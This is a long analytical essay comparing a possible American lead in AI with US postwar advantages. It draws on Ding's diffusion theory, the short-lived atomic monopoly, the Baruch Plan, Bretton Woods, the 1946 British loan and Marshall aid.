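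A small productivity gain across most of an economy can raise output more than a large gain in one industry. If an industry that accounts for 3 per cent of a country's output doubles its productivity with the same workers and equipment, national output rises by 3 per cent. A tool that makes four fifths of the economy 10 per cent more productive raises national output by 8 per cent.

To spread a technology, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery, a railway or a hospital much more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". In Britain's industrial revolution this included mechanics' institutes with evening lectures, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science. Decades after the invention, the country that has spread the technology most widely pulls ahead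 in productivity, and its economic power grows.

#### How the United States overtook Britain

The clearest test is the period from 1870 to 1914. Judged by its leading sectors, Germany should have won. German companies dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding told The Wire China that the United States was "very far from the scientific research frontier".

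American manufacturers were ahead in a duller field, machine tools. Improved tools could cut metal and wood so precisely that every copy of a part was the same. Workers no longer had to file each piece until it fitted, so a factory could assemble goods quickly and replace a broken part from stock. Techniques that gunmakers had developed spread easily to sewing machines, then bicycles and eventually cars. By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain in productivity and was still ahead of Germany.

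Ding reads the Japanese challenge of the 1980s in the same way. Japanese companies dominated several leading industries, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and helped produce its productivity boom in the 1990s. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang objects that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, however well it used computers. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, since in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent. China's total is now about 65 per cent. Population makes it unsurprising that Japan never became the larger economy, but it does not explain why Japan stopped catching up in output per person, which is closer to what Ding wants to explain.

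Drezner finds Ding's book persuasive about the past but of limited use for policy. He sees no reliable way to tell in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose, and if the gains take decades to appear, few politicians will have a reason to pursue them. He also complains that the theory leaves out politics, since every new technology creates losers who may resist it. Ding accepts part of this, noting that the benefits of spreading a technology go to many people who each gain a little, whereas favouring an industry benefits a small group.

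### American success after 1945

Ding does not apply his theory to the postwar order, so the application here is a reconstruction. By 1945 American manufacturers had spent two generations learning to use machine tools, standard parts and electric motors. On Ding's account, this experience was the main source of American economic strength, and the bomb was one of its products. The Manhattan Project could build plants the size of towns because the country already had the engineers, equipment and electricity. The Soviet Union copied the bomb in four years but never came close to American productivity.

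So the United States did not get rich from the part of its lead that a rival could copy quickly. Someone who reads 1945 this way would worry less about reaching AGI a year before China and more about whether people in American hospitals, factories and government offices know how to use it.

But economic strength did not create an order by itself. The United States was already ahead of Britain in productivity by 1914, and it came out of the First World War stronger still. The Senate then refused to join the League of Nations, and Bretton Woods came thirty years after the United States had overtaken Britain. Ding's theory can help explain how the United States had the economic means to lead after 1945, but not why it chose to lead or why other countries followed. Ding himself said in ECIPE's *GEP Episode 110* (2025) that his book does not fully explain how Britain became a great power, only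 how technology could have given it economic leadership.

His theory also does not imply that every lead fades. An invention may spread to rivals within a few years while the ability to use it stays uneven for much longer. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies this to armies. Ding and Dafoe argue that the countries with the strongest civilian base may keep their military advantage, because an army needs more than one dynamo to adopt electricity. It also needs talent, investment and complementary inventions from civilian industry. They are answering scholars who expect commercial technologies such as AI to narrow the military gap between strong and weak states, because anyone can buy them.

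Writers who agree that use matters more than invention still disagree about which country is ahead. In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed because software skills were more widespread there and its companies had adopted earlier digital technologies more thoroughly. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead, and points to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Both could be right about the sectors they examine. Someone who accepts Ding's theory could therefore expect a lasting American advantage, a lasting Chinese one, or a division like the one Kahl predicts.

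### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

Ding's case against being first depends on the long delay, because a head start of one year hardly matters when the delay is about 40 years. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had to replace the central steam engine, with its shafts and belts, and rearrange the work around many small motors.

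AI could spread much faster because it reaches customers through phones, computers and networks they already have. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, according to Graylin. If AI took only five years to spread through an economy, a one-year lead would cover a fifth of that time.

A better model might also speed up its own adoption. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in their contribution to Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its spread. If it does, that would weaken the most distinctive part of Ding's theory. A factory that wants to use AI today may need software engineers to connect it to old machines and rewrite its procedures. If the model could do that work itself, the country would need fewer trained people. The quality of its models would then partly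 determine how fast it adopted them, so a lead in invention would become a lead in use.

This is the best answer to Ding, but it has limits. A model can write software for a factory, but a cautious regulator can still block its use, and a manager who distrusts it can refuse to use it. Graylin's example of the American military suggests that a large organisation can be more than a year behind the models on sale. Chatbot use is also poor evidence that AI has changed how a company works, just as buying electric lamps was poor evidence that a factory had reorganised.

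Easier adoption would also help rivals. If American models could install themselves in January and Chinese models could do so in July, the United States would gain six months of wider use. That would matter little if both economies then took ten years to reorganise, but a great deal if the wider use produced better chips, more electricity and further improvements in AI before the Chinese models were ready.

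## What the United States led in after 1945, and what its nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States had several leads when the war ended, and only its monopoly of the atomic bomb disappeared within five years. Most of the others took at least twenty years to halve, and some still have not halved. But people who compare an AI lead with 1945 usually assume that a short technological lead produced the American order.

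The output shares in this table are based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who adjusted for price differences between countries. The manufacturing shares are based on estimates by Paul Bairoch. Neither series has a world total for 1945, so the figures for that year are approximate.

| Lead | Size around 1945 | When it had halved or gone |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Probably 30 to 35% in 1945; 27% in 1950 | Halved from the 1945 level around 2010; about 15% now |
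| Manufacturing | Close to half in 1945; 45% in 1953 | Halved in the 2000s |
| Monetary gold | About 60% of official reserves outside the Soviet Union; about 70% in 1949 | Halved by the late 1960s |
| Naval power | A fleet larger than all other navies together | Still first by tonnage; China has had more warships since the late 2010s |
| Air power | The largest air force, with the only bombers equipped for atomic weapons | Readiness collapsed within a year; Soviet bombers and missiles could reach American cities by the late 1950s |
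| Civilian technology | Output per hour worked about twice western Europe's | Gap halved by about 1980 |
| Atomic weapons | Sole possession | Monopoly gone on 29 August 1949; larger arsenal until the 1970s |

The military leads were less useful than they look, because the armed forces demobilized so quickly. A year after the fighting stopped, the army air forces had 30,000 qualified mechanics, down from 350,000, and only 18 per cent of their aircraft were ready to fly. The planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, and the plan for 1947 was $15 billion, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (2026).

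### Half of world output?

The United States is far more likely to have produced 30 to 35 per cent of the world's output in 1945 than the half that writers often claim, which Maddison's series rules out. In that series, measured in 1990 dollars, American output was about $1.64 trillion in 1945, and the rest of the world produced about $3.9 trillion in 1950. If the American share had been one half, the rest of the world would also have produced $1.64 trillion in 1945, and its output would have had to grow by 19 per cent a year to reach the 1950 level. The American share would be about 30 per cent if other countries together produced slightly more in 1945 than in 1940, and about 35 per cent if they produced about 15 per cent less.

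The claim probably survives because it is nearly true of other measures. The United States made close to half of the world's manufactured goods, and in 1948 George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, wrote that it had about half of the world's wealth. Its share of world output is also higher when measured at market exchange rates. The World Bank's series at those rates starts in 1960 with an American share of about 40 per cent, far above Maddison's figure for that year, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are the better guide to bargaining power, since a government that needs foreign wheat or machinery has to pay for it at those rates.

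The American lead owed more to growth at home than to destruction elsewhere. American output doubled between 1938 and 1945, while Japan's halved between 1940 and 1945 and Germany's in 1946 was less than half its 1938 level. The American share of world output rose from 21 per cent in 1940 to 27 per cent in 1950. If the rest of the world had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 1940s, instead of less than 1 per cent, the American share in 1950 would still have been about 25 per cent. The war had a larger effect on the American share of world manufacturing. Bairoch puts that share at 31 per cent in 1938, 45 per cent in 1953 and about 31 per cent in 1980, although 1938 was a slump year and the share had been 39 per cent in 1928.

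The part of the American economic lead that came from wartime destruction was short-lived. By about 1950 western Europe was producing more than it had before the war. Until then, its governments needed American food, coal and machinery but had few dollars to pay for them, and they were also negotiating with Washington over Marshall aid and NATO. This temporary lead, on top of a longer-lasting one, probably gave the United States more bargaining power in western Europe than the bomb did.

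### Where the technological lead came from

Nelson and Wright (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership*, divided the postwar technological lead into two parts. The older part was in mass production. By the late nineteenth century American manufacturers had cheap coal, iron ore, copper and oil, and the world's largest market of well-paid customers, so they could afford big factories full of specialised machines. The newer part was in science-based industries, such as electronics and computers, and came from heavy postwar spending on research, much of it by the federal government, and from the large number of Americans who went to university.

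Wright found in *Origins of American Industrial Success* that the most consistent feature of American manufactured exports between 1879 and 1940 was their heavy use of natural resources. This dependence grew over the half-century before the Depression. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System 1880-1990*, the United States extracted more of these resources partly because it pioneered institutions for research and teaching in geology and mining engineering.

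European engineers could visit American factories and buy American machines, but their countries did not close the gap for decades. Their home markets were smaller, and much of the knowledge passed directly between machine makers, their customers, engineers who changed jobs and others like them. Wright later described technological progress as the work of such networks, which he thought were strongly national.

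The newer part of the lead may have begun earlier than Nelson and Wright thought. *How Industrial Research Labs Turned the U.S. Into a Tech Superpower* (2026) describes a study of 1.6 million patents that dates the American rise to an abrupt change in the 1920s, when companies reorganised invention around research laboratories. If that is right, the United States had been ahead for about twenty years when it built the bomb.

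Nelson and Wright think the lead eroded because the conditions behind it were no longer unique to the United States. Tariffs fell and transport became cheaper, so a Japanese carmaker could buy ore at the world price and sell cars to Americans. Other rich countries trained more engineers and spent more on research, while multinational companies took their methods abroad. By promoting freer trade after 1945, Washington helped end the advantage American firms had gained from their huge home market.

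Air & Space Forces Magazine says the United States dominated technology from the Second World War until "sometime in the 1970s". It cites a late-1980s survey in which a third of 125 industrial chief executives thought other countries had already overtaken the United States. The productivity boom of the 1990s suggests that they were too pessimistic. Even if they were right, the lead had lasted about forty years, far longer than a lead in frontier models is expected to last.

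### A monopoly with few bombs

The atomic monopoly is much closer in length to the lead people expect in AI, but the United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected to make three bombs in August, five in November and seven in December, according to *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. That pace would have produced about 20 by the new year. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count as two. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from NRDC, an American environmental group that keeps its own figures, has higher numbers but shows the same slow start.

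| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Bomb production slowed because the war was over. Many scientists left Los Alamos, and one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford closed in 1946 because its core was deteriorating. In early 1947 the government probably had parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. The stockpile grew quickly only after tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved designs that needed less material for each bomb.

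Aircraft were also scarce. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, it had only about 20 bombers that were fit for duty and could carry an atomic bomb, according to *Council of War*, an official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts the number of converted bombers at 60 in late 1948, which would mean most were not ready. It adds that crews aiming by radar at night could not be sure of dropping a bomb within a mile or two of the target. But by April 1950, Strategic Air Command had 512 bombers, and half of them could carry atomic bombs.

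The armed forces did not hold the bombs. Truman had given them to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, he refused to transfer them to the military. The American monopoly was almost over by the time the United States had a nuclear force that could do enormous damage.

### How long Washington thought it had

American leaders did not know how long they would be alone with the bomb. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, thought that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, while Groves later spoke of as many as twenty. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the official forecasts of the first Soviet bomb:

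- **October 1946:** between 1950 and 1953
- **December 1947:** probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951
- **July 1948:** mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest
- **24 August 1949:** the same as in July 1948

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Burr (2009) found that a paper dated 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, still gave mid-1953 as the expected date.

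The analysts went wrong mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar surveys had found little good ore there, the United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere, and from 1946 exporters faced restrictions on related equipment. But Soviet mines in the Urals were already producing usable ore. There was evidence of this at the time, but the analysts trusted the geological surveys instead. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of metal a month.

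Anyone who measures the American lead in AI by counting China's chips could make the same mistake. Chip controls may still work, because an advanced chip is much harder to replace than ore that a country can dig up at home.

Espionage shortened the monopoly by less than people often suppose. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet scientists detailed information on the Nagasaki bomb, and the first device they tested was a copy of it. Burr, drawing on the historian David Holloway, estimates that this saved them a year or two. Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951, still well before the date the CIA had thought most likely. The stolen designs did not give them uranium or a working reactor. Problems with the plutonium reactor delayed the Soviet test by eighteen months, according to Weapons and Warfare, which is about as much time as espionage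 had saved. Soviet scientists had also known since Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which secrecy could not hide.

### Atomic diplomacy in 1945

The historian Gar Alperovitz gave the best-known account of how Washington tried to use the bomb as leverage over Moscow. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), he argued that Japan was close to surrender in the summer of 1945, and that Truman used the bomb largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had called the bomb a "master card" in his diary. The physicist Leo Szilard remembered James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable. Truman also delayed the Potsdam conference until July, when the bomb would be ready to test.

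Alperovitz's critics accept much of this evidence but dispute his conclusions. Barton Bernstein argued that Truman inherited a weapon that his advisers had always expected to use, so any effect on Moscow was a bonus. Robert Maddox accused Alperovitz of quoting documents misleadingly. Truman's behaviour at Potsdam is hard to reconcile with either view. He arrived wanting the Soviet Union to join the war against Japan, and told his wife that he had got what he came for. After a full report of the bomb test arrived, Byrnes began to hope that Japan would surrender before Soviet troops had advanced far in Asia. Most likely, Truman mainly wanted to end the war, and he and Byrnes also welcomed the effect they expected on Stalin.

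The United States gained little from its nuclear monopoly in negotiations with the Soviet Union in late 1945. When the foreign ministers met in London in September, Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded nothing and joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The meeting ended without agreement. In Moscow that December, Byrnes agreed to accept the two governments in return for minor changes to them. The Soviets agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but that committed them to very little.

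Two other cases are better candidates for a success. Alperovitz points to Bulgaria, which postponed an election in August 1945 after western protests. But Bulgaria held the vote in November with the communists still in control. In Japan, Stalin asked to occupy the northern half of Hokkaido and gave up when Truman refused. The bomb may have influenced him, but American forces were also about to occupy the rest of the country.

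In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway argues that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about starting a war but less willing to compromise, because he thought any concession would look like fear. If so, the bomb made Byrnes's task harder. Stalin had also responded on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, by ordering an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The committee thought this would be safer than inspecting national programmes, because any country caught running such a plant on its own would clearly be breaking the rules.

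Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added that violators must face punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would hand over its knowledge and bombs in stages as the new system began to work. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, before discussing controls. On 30 December the UN commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

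The order of inspection and disarmament mattered more than the veto. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had the only bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their bombs and gained a list of targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its weapons before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

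A more generous American offer might not have changed the result, because Stalin already had his own programme and probably meant to finish it whatever happened. But Baruch's plan was a weak example of strategic restraint, since the United States would have given up its advantage only in the plan's final stage.

The United States also shared little with its allies. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended atomic cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Five months later the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb.

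### Berlin

The nuclear monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the most dangerous crisis of those years. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The American commander in Germany wanted to send an armed convoy, but the Joint Chiefs thought allied forces were too weak to win if the Soviets resisted. Truman chose an airlift instead, and in July he also approved sending B-29 bombers to Europe.

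The B-29s sent were the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. *Council of War* admits that Soviet observers could have worked this out from the aircraft's shape, but concludes that the threat still made Moscow hesitate before adding to the pressure. It cites a senior Soviet officer who later said that war over Berlin would have been "suicide". Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs America's nuclear bombers today, also credits the threat of bombing with deterring a Soviet invasion.

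Both are accounts by American military institutions, and the officer was speaking afterwards. At most, the evidence supports the claim that fear of war, including atomic war, helped keep Soviet forces from shooting down the transport aircraft. The airlift kept the city supplied through the winter, and a western embargo hurt eastern Germany. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

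The bombers had a more lasting effect on relations with Britain. In September 1948 the two air forces agreed to keep one group of American bombers and one of fighters in England at all times, and American aircraft have been based there ever since. The United States wanted this arrangement partly because the B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from American soil and return. The war plan of 1948 relied on bases in Britain, Newfoundland and the area between Cairo and Khartoum, so even with a nuclear monopoly the United States needed its allies' permission to deliver its bombs.

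### Why nobody struck first

A few people wanted the United States to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before the American nuclear monopoly ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. Some air force officers agreed, but no president came close to trying either.

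The likely military result was one reason. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effect of the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. The plan assumed 133 bombs, more than twice the official stockpile at the end of 1948. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Red Army from overrunning western Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia. This estimate is the closest thing to a contemporary answer to the claim that a few bombs could have given the United States control of the world.

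Truman also hated the weapon. Wellerstein (2025) uses the diary of Lilienthal, who by then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, to show how often Truman said in private that he never wanted to use it again. At the meeting about custody in July 1948, he told his defence chiefs, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it was for killing women and children, and they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. That September, however, he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision to use it, but would do so if necessary.

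The faulty forecasts may also have made a preventive war less tempting. A government that expects to have the only bombs until 1953 has little reason to start a war in 1948. Talk of a preventive attack grew louder after the monopoly ended, when delay looked more dangerous. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly called for a war to compel peace in August 1950, and the White House disowned the speech. NSC 68, a strategy review completed that April, had already rejected a surprise attack because Americans would find it repugnant and it would probably not force a surrender.

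The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) puts more weight on character. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he calls American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s and doubts that China's leaders expect the same of Washington today. Truman did show restraint, but nobody can tell whether he would have shown as much with a thousand bombs and the aircraft to carry them. A leader in AI with more usable power than Truman had might behave differently.

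### A hierarchy that Moscow accepted

Events after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 give some idea of what the American monopoly had achieved. According to Burr, having a bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South in 1950. That suggests the monopoly had made him more cautious, but the bomb was only one influence, since the communist victory in China in October 1949 also strengthened his side. In Washington, the Soviet test was one of the reasons for NSC 68, which called for a huge increase in military spending.

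The United States went on to build an arsenal far larger than any it had during the monopoly. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953, when the official American stockpile was 1,169. New types of weapon gave the United States only brief leads. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb, although the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until 1955. The lead in numbers lasted much longer. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains it. The Soviet Union had perhaps a third as many that year.

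By then the two countries could destroy each other, and they were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. They and Britain signed it on 1 July 1968. Under the treaty, any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear materials. In return, they may have civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. It took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

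Moscow had good reasons to agree. It wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and Washington gave up a plan for a nuclear fleet that its NATO allies would have shared. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because American promises to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea gave those countries less reason to build their own weapons.

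The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up the bomb before it had built one, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it the same status as the United States. Ferguson argues that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their own forces until they had caught up, and talks on those limits did begin only in 1969. The treaty was easier for them to accept because it mostly restricted other countries. It is the clearest case of Washington writing a lasting nuclear advantage into rules, but Washington had to share that advantage with its main rival to get the treaty.

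Ferguson wants the United States and China to make a similar bargain over AI models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos while only those two countries can build them. Inspectors would have a harder job than they do with uranium, because someone who steals a model can copy it in hours.

The treaty also rewarded countries that tested early enough, even if they were not first. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, nineteen years after the United States but a little over two years before the cut-off date, so it has the same legal status under the treaty as the United States. India did not test until 1974, so it does not have that status.

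## How the postwar institutions were built

The United States got more lasting rules out of its money, markets and promises of protection than out of its nuclear monopoly. American officials had planned the economic part of the order before anyone knew whether an atomic bomb would work. By 1942, Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury and John Maynard Keynes, an adviser to the British Treasury, were writing rival monetary plans. Delegates agreed on a final version at Bretton Woods in July 1944. Congress approved American membership of the resulting institutions in an act that CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code dates to 31 July 1945. That was six days before Hiroshima, when very few members of Congress knew that the bomb existed.

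The alliances came later, once relations with Moscow had broken down. NATO followed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade. The security treaty with Japan came two years after the first Soviet atomic test, during the Korean War.

### Bretton Woods

White and Keynes both wanted to prevent a return to the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies against each other and blocked payments abroad. They disagreed about who should have to correct trade imbalances. Keynes proposed a clearing union in which countries would settle their debts in a new international currency, the bancor. A country that imported more than it exported could run an overdraft, while one with a large surplus would pay a charge on it, so creditors as well as debtors would have a reason to reduce their imbalances. The United States was certain to be the main creditor, and under Keynes's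 plan it might have had to accept as much as $23 billion in bancor for its exports.

White's plan limited that risk. Each member would pay a fixed subscription, called a quota, into a fund, partly in gold and partly in its own currency. A member could buy limited amounts of other members' currencies when it ran short. The American quota was $2.75 billion, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) could not make the United States contribute more. White's version won, mainly because the United States held most of the world's monetary gold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, any agreement had to reflect Washington's preferences.

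A country's quota determined how much it contributed, how much it could draw and how many votes it had, as the Bretton Woods Committee explains. Quotas were supposed to follow economic size, but Raymond Mikesell, the Treasury economist who wrote the formula, later recalled that White had asked for an American quota of about $2.9 billion and a British one of about half that, with the Soviet Union and China next. Mikesell tried different weights for national income, reserves and trade until the results came close to those targets.

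Each IMF member received 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. If all 44 countries had joined, the United States would have had about 28 per cent of the votes. Any change in quotas needed four fifths of the votes, so the United States could block one alone. Britain had only about 13 per cent, but with the other Commonwealth countries it had about 25 per cent, enough to block a change if they all voted together.

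The dollar's special role came from practice as much as from the rules. Members had to state the value of their currencies in gold or dollars. Only the United States was committed to selling gold to other governments at a fixed $35 an ounce, so most countries tied their currencies to the dollar and kept dollars in reserve.

Washington conceded a good deal on timing and exceptions. Members could restrict capital movements and keep their wartime exchange controls for five years, sometimes longer. If dollars became scarce, the Fund could allow members to limit their purchases of American goods. The World Bank was to lend for reconstruction and also for development, which Latin American delegates had pressed for.

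The Fund came into existence in December 1945, when its first 29 members signed the agreement, according to Federal Reserve History. The Soviet Union had helped to negotiate it but never joined. At the first meeting of governors, in March 1946, Keynes wanted the headquarters in New York, but the Americans overrode him and put both the Fund and the World Bank in Washington.

### The British loan

The United States could demand a great deal from Britain in return for a loan, but some of its demands achieved little. In August 1945 it abruptly ended Lend-Lease, under which it had supplied its allies during the war without immediate payment. Britain could not pay for the imports it needed. It also owed about £3.5 billion, or $14 billion, to countries such as India and Egypt, which had supplied it on credit. These countries held the money in London as *sterling balances*, and British controls stopped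 them from changing it into dollars.

Keynes went to Washington in September to ask for help. He thought Britain's wartime sacrifices entitled it to a gift, or at least an interest-free loan. The British hoped for $5 billion to $6 billion, according to an internal Federal Reserve account of the talks. The Americans insisted on 2 per cent interest, enough to cover their government's own cost of borrowing.

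American officials disagreed about how much to offer Britain. The State Department cared most about opening up British trade and would have paid well for it, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted the same commitments for less money. Truman settled on a loan of $3.75 billion, and the State Department still got nearly all the commitments it wanted. Keynes's team had proposed $5 billion, with $2 billion of it as a grant.

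Britain also had to pay $650 million for surplus property and supplies left over from Lend-Lease. The UK Foreign Office's *Financial Agreement* (1946) set 50 annual payments, starting at the end of 1951, of about $31.8 million for each billion borrowed. That came to about $119 million a year on the new money and $140 million on the whole debt. The British had said $100 million was the most they could afford.

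The British won some of the arguments. They could skip a year's interest if the IMF certified that Britain's average overseas income had fallen below the cost of its prewar level of imports. The Americans also wanted a strict test of Britain's reserves but settled for vague wording, and they gave up trying to cap British payments to holders of sterling balances.

*What’s the Context (2020)*, by historians at the British Foreign Office, lists other things the Americans asked for, including longer leases on military bases, better access for their airlines, and an end to imperial preference (the lower tariffs that Britain and its empire charged each other). But the financial agreement has no clause abolishing imperial preference. In a separate statement, Britain promised only to negotiate about it.

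#### Convertibility

The hardest condition required Britain to make the pound convertible, so that anyone who earned pounds in ordinary trade could exchange them for dollars. Britain had to do this within a year of the loan taking effect, instead of using the longer transition that the IMF's rules allowed. The Americans wanted to end the bilateral payment deals that steered European and Latin American countries towards British goods. They said Congress would reject the loan without this condition. The British protested until the morning of the public announcement, then gave in.

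The State Department's *United States Draft Memorandum of Understanding on Financial Matters*, dated 2 December, proposed a deadline of the end of 1946 for freeing the current earnings of the sterling area, the group of countries that used the pound for trade and reserves. The signed agreement moved the deadline to one year after Congress provided the money. Congress took seven months to do so, and the deadline became 15 July 1947.

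Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, persuaded the cabinet to accept the loan, largely because he wanted to keep the United States close. Parliament then considered the loan, the IMF and World Bank, and American proposals for a trade organisation in a single motion (Hansard, 1945), so a member who wanted the money had to vote for the rest as well. In Congress, growing alarm about the Soviet Union helped the loan pass the Senate by 46 votes to 34 and the House by 219 to 155.

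American prices rose by more than a third between the end of 1945 and the summer of 1947, so the loan bought much less than planned. The US government saw some of the danger and, on the day the pound became convertible, announced a delay until September for 14 countries, according to Hansard's *Sterling Convertibility Correspondence*.

The delay did not prevent a run on the pound. An Argentine exporter who sold beef in London, for example, could now demand dollars, and had good reason to, because the steel and tractors that Argentina needed came mostly from the United States. Britain had to find those dollars, so its loan was in effect paying for other countries' purchases of American goods. Between 15 July and 12 August, Britain drew $600 million of the loan, and it had lost an equal sum by the time the crisis ended.

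On Sunday 17 August the cabinet decided to suspend convertibility the next day, notifying Washington but not consulting it. Knapp (1947), a Federal Reserve official, described what followed in a secret memorandum. John Snyder, the treasury secretary, asked for a short delay while lawyers looked for a way to fit the suspension into the agreement, which allowed exceptions "in exceptional cases". Some American officials feared that Britain would repudiate the agreement if they cut off the money, while others thought it would back down.

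Their final offer was that Britain would still receive the sums it had already requested if it exchanged letters with Washington and stopped drawing on the loan, but nothing more if it acted alone. Britain accepted, and on 20 August it suspended convertibility, which had lasted about five weeks.

Part of the loan was still unspent then, although histories often say Britain had used it all. The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that $400 million remained in December 1947, when Snyder got congressional leaders to agree to release it. At the rate Britain was losing reserves in mid-August, about $175 million in six days, that would have lasted about two weeks.

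The Americans could make Britain promise convertibility because no other lender could offer as much money, but Britain did not have enough dollars to keep the promise. The Americans could not easily punish Britain for failing, because a bankrupt Britain would have been a poor ally and a poor market for American goods. Snyder later told the Truman Library that a good part of the loan should have been a grant, although he also blamed poor British planning.

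No other major currency attempted full convertibility until the end of 1958. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* also cites the sterling crisis as a major reason Washington sent Marshall aid directly to Europe, bypassing the Fund and the Bank. The crisis may have affected the details, but Secretary of State George Marshall proposed the aid on 5 June 1947, six weeks before the pound became convertible.

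Washington did get something lasting from the loan, since it helped bring Britain into the IMF and the trade talks. The general promise not to restrict payments was due to expire at the end of 1951, after which only the IMF's rules would apply. Britain made its last repayment in December 2006.

### Marshall aid

The United States gave most Marshall Plan aid as grants. It spent $13.3 billion between 1948 and 1952 (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2026), about 5 per cent of one year's American output. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* notes that American payments to Europe had been larger per year in 1945–47, but those came through several earlier schemes. The Marshall Plan was a single programme covering most of western Europe, with common aims and a planned end.

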